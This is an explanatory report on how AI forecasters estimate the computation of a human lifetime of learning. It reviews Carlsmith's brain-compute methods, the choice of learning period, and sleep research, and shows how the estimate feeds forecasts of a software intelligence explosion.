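# Human lifetime learning compute and forecasts of how far AI software can improve

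## What is a human lifetime learning budget?

A human lifetime learning budget is an estimate of how much computation a person's brain performs between birth and adult competence. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) get it by multiplying two numbers: the rate at which the brain computes, and the time a person spends growing up and learning. With the usual values the calculation is short:

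1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros, and a FLOP is a single arithmetic step. The calculation appears in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy on when "transformative AI" (TAI) might arrive. TAI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra supposed that an intelligent person takes about a billion (1e9) seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. Other authors say 30 years, or 9.5e8 seconds, which also rounds to 1e9.

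Forecasters compare the human total with the FLOP used to train AI systems to estimate how far and how fast AI could improve itself. Suppose an AI system needs 1,000 times the human total to become as capable as a person. Since people reach that capability with a thousandth of the computation, AI methods might in principle become about 1,000 times more efficient.

A computation of 1e24 FLOP is large, but existing supercomputers can do it. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the main source for the brain's rate, lists a V100 graphics chip at about 1e14 FLOP/s and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4e17 FLOP/s. At those speeds, 1e24 FLOP would take roughly 317 years on the single chip and 29 days on Fugaku (these times are not Carlsmith's).

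### Operations, rates and orders of magnitude

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a rate, and multiplying it by a time in seconds gives a total in FLOP. The brain figure of 1e15 is in FLOP/s, while the lifetime budget of 1e24 is in FLOP. Many writers use "FLOPs" for either, so it is worth checking which one they mean.

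Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and concluded that 1e15 is more likely than not to be enough. He also assumed that the computer has adequate memory and can move data fast enough, which real machines often cannot. So 1e24 FLOP is the work a computer would do if it ran a brain-equivalent program for thirty years, not a count of operations that neurons perform. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, with 1e14 for what it calls the "cognitive brain".

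An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so four OOMs make a factor of 10,000. A factor of 5 is about 0.7 OOM, because log10(5) ≈ 0.7. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the growth of training compute for frontier language models as 5× a year, or 0.7 OOM a year. At that pace, training compute grows by one OOM about every 17 months. OOMs are convenient here because the estimates are so rough that an author who gives the human budget as 1e24 does not mean to rule out 3e24.

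### Training, running and software

Developers use computation on an AI model in two ways. They train it once, by running it repeatedly on data and adjusting its internal numbers, and then run the finished model whenever someone wants an answer. Training usually takes far more computation than a single use. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go, learned from about five million games against itself.

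The same brain tissue learns and acts at the same time, so the lifetime budget counts all of the brain's computation during the learning period as training. It is the brain's running rate multiplied by the number of seconds in that period. The comparable quantity for an AI model is its training compute, the total FLOP used to make the model, excluding the compute its users consume later.

Another difference between AI systems and people is that a trained system can be copied. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this early, pointing out in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that each customer's copy of a speech-recognition program is "born" fully educated. A developer pays for training once, whereas every person has to go through the 1e24 FLOP again. An AI system that learns much less efficiently than a person may therefore still be the cheaper worker, which the lifetime comparison doesn't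 show because it covers only the efficiency of learning.

Training efficiency means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Gains in it count as software progress. "Software" is a broad word in this literature, and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts under it every source of AI progress except additional compute:

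- the learning algorithms themselves
- the training data
- fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to particular uses
- scaffolding, the ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps
- techniques that get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer

Forecasters use effective compute to put software and hardware on one scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the compute efficiency gain multiplied by training compute. If a new method needs a tenth of the training compute that an old method needed to reach the same capability, then 1e24 FLOP used with the new method equals 1e25 effective FLOP relative to the old one. Effective compute is always measured relative to the software of a reference date. Tom Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) uses the hypothetical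 example of one FLOP with 2025 software being worth ten with 2020 software.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports annual growth figures that John Crox took from Epoch's data in 2025: 3.6× from physical compute and 3.0× from software, for about 10.7× in effective compute. That is roughly 0.55 OOM plus 0.48 OOM, or a little over one OOM a year. Software progress is much harder to measure than hardware progress. The same essay notes that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude depending on whether researchers measure it on an easy task or a hard one, so a claim about training efficiency means little unless it specifies the capability.

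"Effective compute" also has more than one meaning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it to mean the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies when it runs AI researchers, which is about running models, not training them. From here on, this report uses the term in the training sense.

### The two formulas

Everything later rests on two lines of arithmetic. The first is the budget:

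human budget (FLOP) = brain's rate (FLOP/s) × learning time (seconds)

The second is the gap between an AI system and a person:

gap (OOMs) = log10(AI training compute) − log10(human budget)

If a hypothetical system needed 3e26 FLOP of training, that would be 300 times 1e24 FLOP. The gap is about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), because the base-10 logarithms of the two numbers are about 26.5 and 24.

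The first formula gives a lifetime budget, which leaves out the compute evolution used to shape a newborn's brain. In a 2022 summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI points out that the question "how much compute trained the human brain?" is ambiguous, because one could count a single lifetime or every nervous system since the first neurons.

The second formula is valid only if the AI system and the person are equally capable. Cotra estimates that training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP. The formula would then give a gap of −1 OOM, implying that AlphaStar's training was ten times more efficient than a human upbringing. For ResNet-152, the gap would be −5 OOMs. These results are nonsense because AlphaStar only plays one game and ResNet-152 only labels pictures, while a 32-year-old can do either passably and also hold a job. Conversely, if an AI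 system is more capable than the person, the formula overstates how inefficient its training was, because some of the extra compute went toward the extra capability.

AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, so whether one equals a human in capability is always a judgement. The human benchmark is also imprecise, because the same 1e24 FLOP covers the upbringing of a leading AI researcher and of someone who never took an interest in AI. Forecasters mostly deal with this by assuming equal capability, so their conclusions depend on that assumption. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would follow if GPT-6, then a future model, were as capable as a human.

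### How the comparison changed its purpose

Early comparisons between brains and computers left out learning time. Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), took the brain to be 100,000 times as large, and arrived at 100 million MIPS. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have that much power in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) put the brain at 1e16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy as much around 2023. Both men were estimating the hardware needed to run a mind. The standard objection, according to Carlsmith, is that hardware is no use without the right software, and that in machine learning, producing the software also takes computation. Cotra's lifetime anchor considered this training computation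 instead of the running rate, using the 1e24 total to estimate what it would take to train transformative AI. It was one of six hypotheses in her report, and she doubted it. Since 2025, the research organisation Forethought has used the same total to estimate how much further AI software could improve.

These last two uses are in tension. Cotra hypothesized that AI training would take roughly as much compute as the human figure, after an upward adjustment. Forethought's calculation has a large first term only if training takes far more compute than the human figure when AI reaches human level, because Forethought counts the excess as room for improvement. If human-level AI had turned out to need only 1e24 FLOP, the human comparison would offer no evidence of such room.

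### Why the size of the room matters

The forecasts concern a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which AI takes over the work of improving AI software, and the better software supplies more and better research labour to improve it again. This requires no new chips, so the pace doesn't depend on how fast factories can make them. Tadepalli's definition, which is stricter than most, requires progress to keep accelerating by itself while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed, which excludes a one-off jump that then fades.

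Forethought's forecast starts with the arrival of ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), meaning AI that can do all the work of human AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to software R&D, written as *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

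In the simplest growth models, software efficiency becomes infinite in finite time if *r* is above 1. This is impossible, since no program will ever make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Forethought uses the term "effective limits" for the level beyond which software can no longer become more efficient in practice. The headroom is the distance to that level in OOMs. Better data or algorithms might beat human learning, so the headroom includes both the gap between AI training and human learning, which the second formula gives, and any room beyond human learning.

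Forethought's model accounts for limits by lowering *r* by a fixed amount each time software doubles, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. With more headroom, *r* falls by less at each doubling, so progress accelerates for longer and software ends up further along. For example, if *r* started at 2, it would fall to 1 halfway to the ceiling, where progress would stop accelerating. Progress would therefore accelerate over the first 2 OOMs if there were 4 OOMs of headroom, and over the first 5 if there were 10.

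If the brain's rate is ten times lower, the human budget falls to 1e23 FLOP and the gap widens by one OOM. The headroom also grows by one OOM if nothing else in the estimate changes. Tadepalli's model has no ceiling, and his test of whether an explosion can sustain itself doesn't use the lifetime budget. In Forethought's approach, the headroom is only an upper limit on how far software could improve. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) acknowledges that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before software reaches that limit.

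## How many operations per second does the brain perform?

The lifetime compute budget is proportional to the brain's assumed rate of computation. The figure used here, 1e15 FLOP/s, is an estimate that nobody has measured. Neurons do no floating-point arithmetic, so estimating the brain's rate in FLOP/s requires converting its activity into equivalent operations and deciding how much of that activity to include.

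Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s it takes to match the brain. He thought that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is unlikely (under 10%) to be required. He describes his calculations as back-of-the-envelope and adds that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

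His first statement implies that the median requirement is at most 1e15 FLOP/s, and his second that the 90th percentile is at most 1e21 FLOP/s. The two limits differ by a factor of a million. He gives no matching figure for how low the requirement might be.

### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, explains that studying the brain can show that some rate of computation is enough, but not what the minimum is. He compares this to planning a brick bridge across a river when the only example you know is an old brick bridge nearby. You can count its bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 is enough. A cleverer design might need far fewer, but you can't tell how many fewer from the count.

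Carlsmith thinks it is unclear what it means for some number of FLOP/s to be "equivalent" to the brain, just as it is unclear what it would mean for some number of bricks to be equivalent to a steel bridge. The brain's equivalent could mean the least computation that would do the brain's tasks by any method, the least that would do them in a brain-like way, or the amount that the first human-level AI will use. The second meaning requires a standard for how brain-like the method must be. A program might copy only the division of work between the two hemispheres, or it might copy every ion channel, and he found no principled cutoff between these extremes.

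Forecasters who use 1e15 FLOP/s to calculate a lifetime budget often treat it as the brain's actual speed, which can make them underestimate or overestimate how far software can improve. If 1e13 FLOP/s would also be enough, human-level learning is possible with 100 times less computation than they think, and they have underestimated the room for improvement by the same factor. If 1e15 FLOP/s is not enough, they have overestimated it. On Carlsmith's wording, the probability that it is not enough could be nearly one half.

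"Given the right software" is also a demanding condition. Carlsmith thought in 2020 that fast enough computers probably already existed, but that this was very little evidence about when people would produce a program to match the brain. Forecasts of software progress mostly concern how hard it is to find such a program.

### Counting spikes through synapses

Carlsmith puts the most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. A neuron occasionally fires an electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There it triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed for this standard signalling, for learning, and for all other signals.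 Adam Marblestone, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, thought this division was reasonable, according to the foundation's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*.

The cost of signalling at synapses is the product of three inputs:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
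| Product (FLOP/s) | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The synapse count comes from about 1e11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The low and high products differ by four orders of magnitude, of which one comes from the synapse count, one from the firing rate, and two from the number of operations per spike. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1e15, though Carlsmith does not say he reached his figure this way.

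Carlsmith's firing rate is lower than the one many earlier authors used. Nick Bostrom, for example, assumed in 1998 that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second, and estimated 1e17 operations per second for the brain. Experts whom Carlsmith interviewed tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second. He went lower mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may also overstate the average, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

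A spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that modellers call the synaptic weight. Adding this weight to the voltage takes one FLOP, which is the low value in the table. In reality, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's high value of 100 FLOP includes those 40 and a margin for other complications.

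A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might look negligible, but a simulation may update each neuron 1,000 times a second or more while a typical synapse receives at most one spike. Carlsmith compares neuron models of increasing detail, each multiplied by 1e11 neurons:

- A simple threshold function of the kind used in artificial neural networks, at 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds, comes to 1e13 FLOP/s.
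- Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model, at 13 FLOP per millisecond, comes to about 1e15.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which has equations for the flow of ions through the cell membrane, needs 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond and comes to about 1e17.

He believes the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary and uses it for his high estimate, so the range for firing is again 1e13 to 1e17.

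The compute used for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, and possibly less than one if the relevant changes are slow enough. Under Hebbian rules, a classic family of models in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on both sides of it, each update might take 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network without learning. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several interacting variables, might multiply it by 2 to 30. Energy use loosely supports these estimates. By Lennie's figures, more than half of the energy in the neocortex goes to standard signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else.

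Carlsmith includes learning because picking up a new skill is one of the tasks a brain can perform. His rate is therefore meant to cover a brain that is still learning, as the lifetime calculation requires.

He adds no compute for the remaining signals, such as those that pass through glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), through direct electrical junctions or by slow chemical diffusion. Some of them clearly affect behaviour, but he expects them to need little compute by comparison, since each is slower than standard signalling, less precisely targeted, less common, or less clearly involved in the brain's tasks. For instance, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide. Adding up synapses, firing and learning would give 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, but he rounds this to 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter.

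### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, at least partly, and scales up the computer's operations per second to the whole brain. It does not require modelling cells. Carlsmith applied it to the retina and the visual cortex, but gives it less weight than the mechanistic method.

Moravec estimated that the retina performs 1e9 calculations per second by multiplying a million output cells by 10 detections of an edge or a movement per second and 100 calculations per detection. The brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, volume, energy use or synapses, so the whole brain would need 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second. But the retina also does other things, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light.

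Recent neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells need far more computation. Carlsmith uses a 2019 model of salamander cells and a 2017 model of primate cells to derive estimates of 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s for a whole human retina, which he scales up to 1e16 to 1e20 for the brain. He counts this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low. Nobody has shown that the networks need to be so big, and he is unsure how their computation would grow from a few cells to a million. He also notes that the salamander network, which works on small black-and-white images, uses about as much computation as programs that recognise objects in much larger colour pictures.

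One of those programs is the basis of his estimate from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2 sorts images into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, and needs 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then needs two guesses: what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into this kind of classification, and how much bigger the program would have to be to match human vision at it fully. In his middle case the share is 1%, the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and the program has to be 100 times bigger:

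1e10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s

His low and high cases widen the range to between 1e13 and 3e17. He says openly that he made the guesses up. He also doubts whether the first one means anything, asking in comparison, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He takes from the exercise only weak reassurance that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

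### Energy and communication

The limit method looks for a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, a result in the physics of computation, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy into the surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on 20 watts at most:

20 joules per second ÷ 3e-21 joules per bit = 7e21 bits erased per second

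If each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce it, then 7e21 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain. A computer doing ordinary arithmetic on the same power would manage fewer operations. Adding two 8-bit numbers leaves one 8-bit number and so erases 8 bits, which limits the computer to about 1e21 additions per second. Current digital circuits erase around 500 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to 1e19 multiplications per second.

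None of these is a strict physical limit on the brain's computation, because a machine can in principle compute without erasing anything, for instance by keeping its inputs. Carlsmith was more persuaded by arguments about how much energy the brain's parts waste. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, so a nearly perfectly efficient hidden process in the same tissue would be surprising. If each operation equivalent to a FLOP uses at least one molecule of ATP, the chemical that supplies cells with energy, the ceiling is about 1e20 FLOP per second. He thinks it very unlikely that the requirement exceeds 7e21 FLOP per second, and this method provides the strongest support for the higher of his two conclusions.

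The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, another of the foundation's advisors, roughly estimated that the brain moves 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. A V100 graphics chip moves 10 times as much over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. One might guess from this that the chip is also at least as good at computing, which would put the brain at 1e14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts instead measured how fast a computer can follow links through a large network, and found that supercomputers have a fairly steady ratio of FLOP/s to links followed per second. Treating each spike through a synapse as one link gives the brain 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100. Carlsmith vetted neither and gives them little weight.

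### Reasons to think the rate is lower

Inputs that Carlsmith accepts can give estimates below 1e15 FLOP/s. With 1e14 synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the total is 1e14 FLOP/s. With one spike every ten seconds, it is 1e13. A critic who prefers these values will say that 1e15 is 10 to 100 times too high, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* also puts its "cognitive brain" at 1e14. The lower values and 1e15 all lie inside the mechanistic range, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The critic is assuming that a single addition captures nearly everything that matters about a spike, and that learning and firing add almost nothing to the total.

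The rate could also be lower than 1e13 if modelling every neuron is unnecessary. Neurons are noisy, and large groups of them often seem to carry the same information. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can be described with about ten variables. Digital hardware is reliable, so it wouldn't need this duplication. Carlsmith says he would have investigated this possibility first, given more time.

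Carlsmith also tried the mechanistic method on a V100, a chip whose speed we know. It has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks 1e9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2e19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's compute in the same way, although he points out that a modeller who picks the wrong level of detail might equally end up with a model too simple to work at all.

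A weaker argument is that people can do without parts of their brains. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and some reports describe people born without one whose intelligence was barely affected, though other researchers dispute these reports. But the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass, and some tasks probably depend on it. Leaving it out would also lower the estimate by less than an order of magnitude.

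Carlsmith finds the arguments for a number below his mechanistic range more convincing than the arguments for one above it. But he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low numbers than the field as a whole.

### Reasons to think the rate is higher

The mechanistic estimate counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and an update every millisecond, even one FLOP per update comes to 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledges that his estimate depends heavily on the choice to count only when spikes arrive.

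Simulating the brain in more physical detail takes more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a simplified network to 1e43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought the necessary level of detail would require between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s. However, they were thinking about copying a brain, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

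The most specific evidence for a high rate concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and they needed seven layers to do it accurately. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the neuron model, one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 1e7 multiply-and-add steps per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. Multiplied by 1e11 neurons, this is 2e21 FLOP/s, and he gives less than a 10% chance that so high a rate is required.

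That multiplication treats every neuron as if it were a large cortical cell. The cortex has only about 16 billion neurons, and half of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells with comparatively few synapses. Applying the per-neuron figure to the cortex alone gives about 3e20 (not Carlsmith's calculation), which is still 300,000 times the usual 1e15.

Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network could probably do the job. They were also predicting the exact timing of spikes, which may matter little to what the brain accomplishes. Carlsmith also objects that a system can be hard to predict without being able to compute anything difficult. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't be used as a supercomputer. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It's possible much of that supposed additional complexity isn't useful*, makes a similar point about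 the circuits behind intelligence. It makes an exception for microscopic worms, which have so few neurons that they probably use every quirk of each one. That would fit with the difficulty of simulating them. Biologists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

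Two studies from 2026 add to the evidence that single neurons are complicated. One came from Beniaguev's group, with Ido Aizenbud as first author, and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (British Friends of the Hebrew University, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, 2026). The researchers ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each neuron with random input, then trained an artificial network with three layers of 128 units to predict the neuron's spikes (PsyPost, *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*). The worse the network's predictions were, the higher they scored the neuron's complexity. Human cortical neurons scored significantly higher than those of rats.

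This favours a higher estimate of operations per neuron, but it is hard to say how much higher. The network was the same size for every cell, so the score ranks neurons by how hard they are to predict but doesn't show how large a network each would need. The study also shares a weakness with the 2020 work, because the researchers again predicted computer models of neurons rather than recordings from living ones.

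The other study appeared in *Science* in July. Scientific American called it the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites can compute independently of the cell body. Earlier measurements in living animals had already shown dendrites spiking five to ten times as often as cell bodies, so the finding is not a complete surprise. It is less clear whether it should raise the FLOP/s estimate. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and applying one non-linear function takes 10, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. A neuron with ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function before the cell body combines the results, can do more interesting things and needs 1,120 FLOP, or 11% more.

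The example leaves out how often the branches need updating. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets about one spike per millisecond, which the basic estimate counts as one FLOP. Recomputing 100 branches every millisecond would take 100 or more times as much compute. So the compute needed to model dendrites depends mainly on how many separate branches matter and how often a model has to update them. To determine that amount, researchers would need to find the smallest model that lets a whole circuit do its job, which is much harder than showing that dendrites compute.

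### What a FLOP count leaves out

A brain-like program may find it harder to get the memory and fast data movement that Carlsmith assumes than to get the arithmetic. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 1e14 to 1e15 bytes, while a V100 has 3e10 bytes of memory. Storing the synapses would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, although ten could supply 1e15 FLOP/s. Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

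Spreading the work over thousands of chips also means moving data between them, and chips waiting for data do no useful arithmetic. A computer with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP/s could fall well short of the brain for this reason alone, even with the right program.

Operation counts also leave out numerical precision. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, and many chips also work with 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Estimates suggest that a neuron's voltage carries 6 to 7 bits of information, and estimates for synaptic strength range from about 5 bits down to one or less. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations are adequate, and his mechanistic estimate is a count of those operations. A conventional digital circuit needs about 3,000 transistors for an 8-bit multiplication and more than 20,000 for a 32-bit one, but forecasters count each as one FLOP when they compare the brain with an AI training run.

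## How much of a life counts as learning?

The other factor in the lifetime budget is time. A forecaster has to decide at what age learning ends and whether sleep, play and poetry lessons count. The table shows the total for each choice if the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s throughout. Forecasters have published only the totals for 30 and 32 years, both rounded to 1e24.

| What counts as learning | Seconds | Total FLOP | Change from 30 full years (OOMs) |
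|---|---|---|---|
| 32 years, all hours | 1.0e9 | 1.0e24 | +0.03 |
| 30 years, all hours | 9.5e8 | 9.5e23 | 0 |
| 20 years, all hours | 6.3e8 | 6.3e23 | −0.18 |
| 15 years, all hours | 4.7e8 | 4.7e23 | −0.30 |
| 30 years, waking hours only (16 a day) | 6.3e8 | 6.3e23 | −0.18 |
| 30 years, 8 focused hours a day | 3.2e8 | 3.2e23 | −0.48 |
| 5,000 hours of study in one field | 1.8e7 | 1.8e22 | −1.72 |

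Only the last row differs from the usual figure by more than a factor of three. Combining two of the cuts, to count only 8 focused hours a day for 15 years, still gives 1.6e23 FLOP, 0.8 OOM below the usual figure.

These are seconds of brain time, and a computer might run a brain-equivalent program faster than a brain does. At ten times the speed, 30 years of learning would take three years but still require 1e24 FLOP. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes roughly estimates the possible speed in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). AlphaStar's training used about 1e23 FLOP in 14 days, so a run of 1e24 FLOP might take 140 days, or about 80 seconds of brain time per second on the clock. This estimate holds only if a brain-like program can be split across many chips as easily as AlphaStar was.

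### The age at which learning ends

Cotra counts the first 32 years of life and Forethought counts the first 30, but neither derives the cutoff from data on when people peak. A billion seconds is about 32 years, and the figure is probably popular partly because it is round.

Byrnes thinks 30 years is far more than transformative AI would need. He points out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and they certainly didn't spend every minute of those 15 years learning efficiently. Counting 15 years instead of 30 halves the total, and counting 20 lowers it by a third. The range from 15 to 32 years spans 0.33 OOM, which fits Byrnes's guess that the effect is less than one OOM. The starting point matters even less. Cotra notes that one could start at conception, because that is when genes begin to be turned into a brain, but the extra nine months add only about 2%.

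The right age to stop counting depends on what the AI is supposed to be able to do. Byrnes's teenagers are evidence about programming, but Forethought's forecast starts with ASARA, which Forethought defines as AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The human counterpart is an average researcher at such a company, who has usually been through school, a degree and some years of research. Even a gifted teenager has had little chance to develop research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth testing. An end point between 25 and 30 therefore suits this target better than 15 does.

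The budget would hardly change if the target were instead the best researcher in the world. Ten more years of experience, from 30 to 40, add 0.12 OOM, yet Forethought expects the best researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. The number of years is a poor guide to expertise, because people with almost the same lifetime budget can differ greatly in what they produce. Byrnes's example has a related weakness, because he picks the fastest learners. Using their age as the end point combines the learning time of exceptional people with the rate of an ordinary brain.

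### Sleep

People sleep for about a third of their lives, and leaving those hours out lowers the total by 0.18 OOM. Whether a forecaster should leave them out depends on what the brain does during sleep, and most of the detailed evidence on that comes from rats.

In the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, some cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. Wilson and McNaughton found that cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Skaggs and McNaughton then found that the cells also fired in the same order, according to the review *Neurophysiological Basis of Sleep's Function on Memory and Cognition*. Neuroscientists call this replay. It runs faster than the original experience and tends to happen during sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of fast, synchronised activity.

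Giri, Kaya and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay*, recorded from seven rats in 16 sessions of about 12 hours each. Each rat ran through an unfamiliar maze for about an hour, then either was free to rest and sleep for about nine hours or was kept awake for five hours before it could sleep. Cells typically went on repeating their firing patterns from the maze for 2.6 hours in the rats that slept and 1.5 hours in those kept awake. In four of the seven sleep-deprived sessions compared, there was almost no repetition. Ripples were at least as frequent without sleep, at roughly one every two seconds, but far fewer of them contained the maze patterns.

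In the same recordings, the median excitatory cell fired 0.62 times a second in the maze and 0.51 times a second during the first hours of natural sleep, a drop of less than a fifth. Inhibitory cells slowed by about a third. In Carlsmith's mechanistic method, the computation needed to simulate synapses rises with the number of spikes, so by that method a sleeping hippocampus needs nearly as much computation as a waking one. These data cover one region in one species, but they are a reason not to treat sleep as time without computation.

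Other researchers have disrupted replay to test whether it helps animals learn, which recordings alone can't show. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* describes an experiment in which rats learned where to find food in a maze with eight arms. While they slept afterwards, the experimenters detected each ripple and interrupted it with an electrical pulse. These rats learned more slowly than control rats, which received pulses outside the ripples, so the pulses alone don't explain the difference. A 2026 study, *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema in rats*, used a similar method on four rats. Interrupting ripples during sleep or rest impaired the rats' ability to learn related material quickly later.

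Two other studies support this. Ramadan, Eschenko and Sara (2009), in *Hippocampal Sharp Wave/Ripples during Sleep for Consolidation of Associative Memory*, recorded rats for two hours after each day's training. Ripples became denser as the rats learned where the rewards were, and the increase correlated with how much the rats improved afterwards. El Oussini, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CA3 hippocampal synaptic plasticity supports ripple physiology during memory consolidation*, blocked the strengthening of synapses, the brain's equivalent of adjusting an AI model's weights, in the hippocampus of mice. They concluded that the brain uses this mechanism while it consolidates memories.

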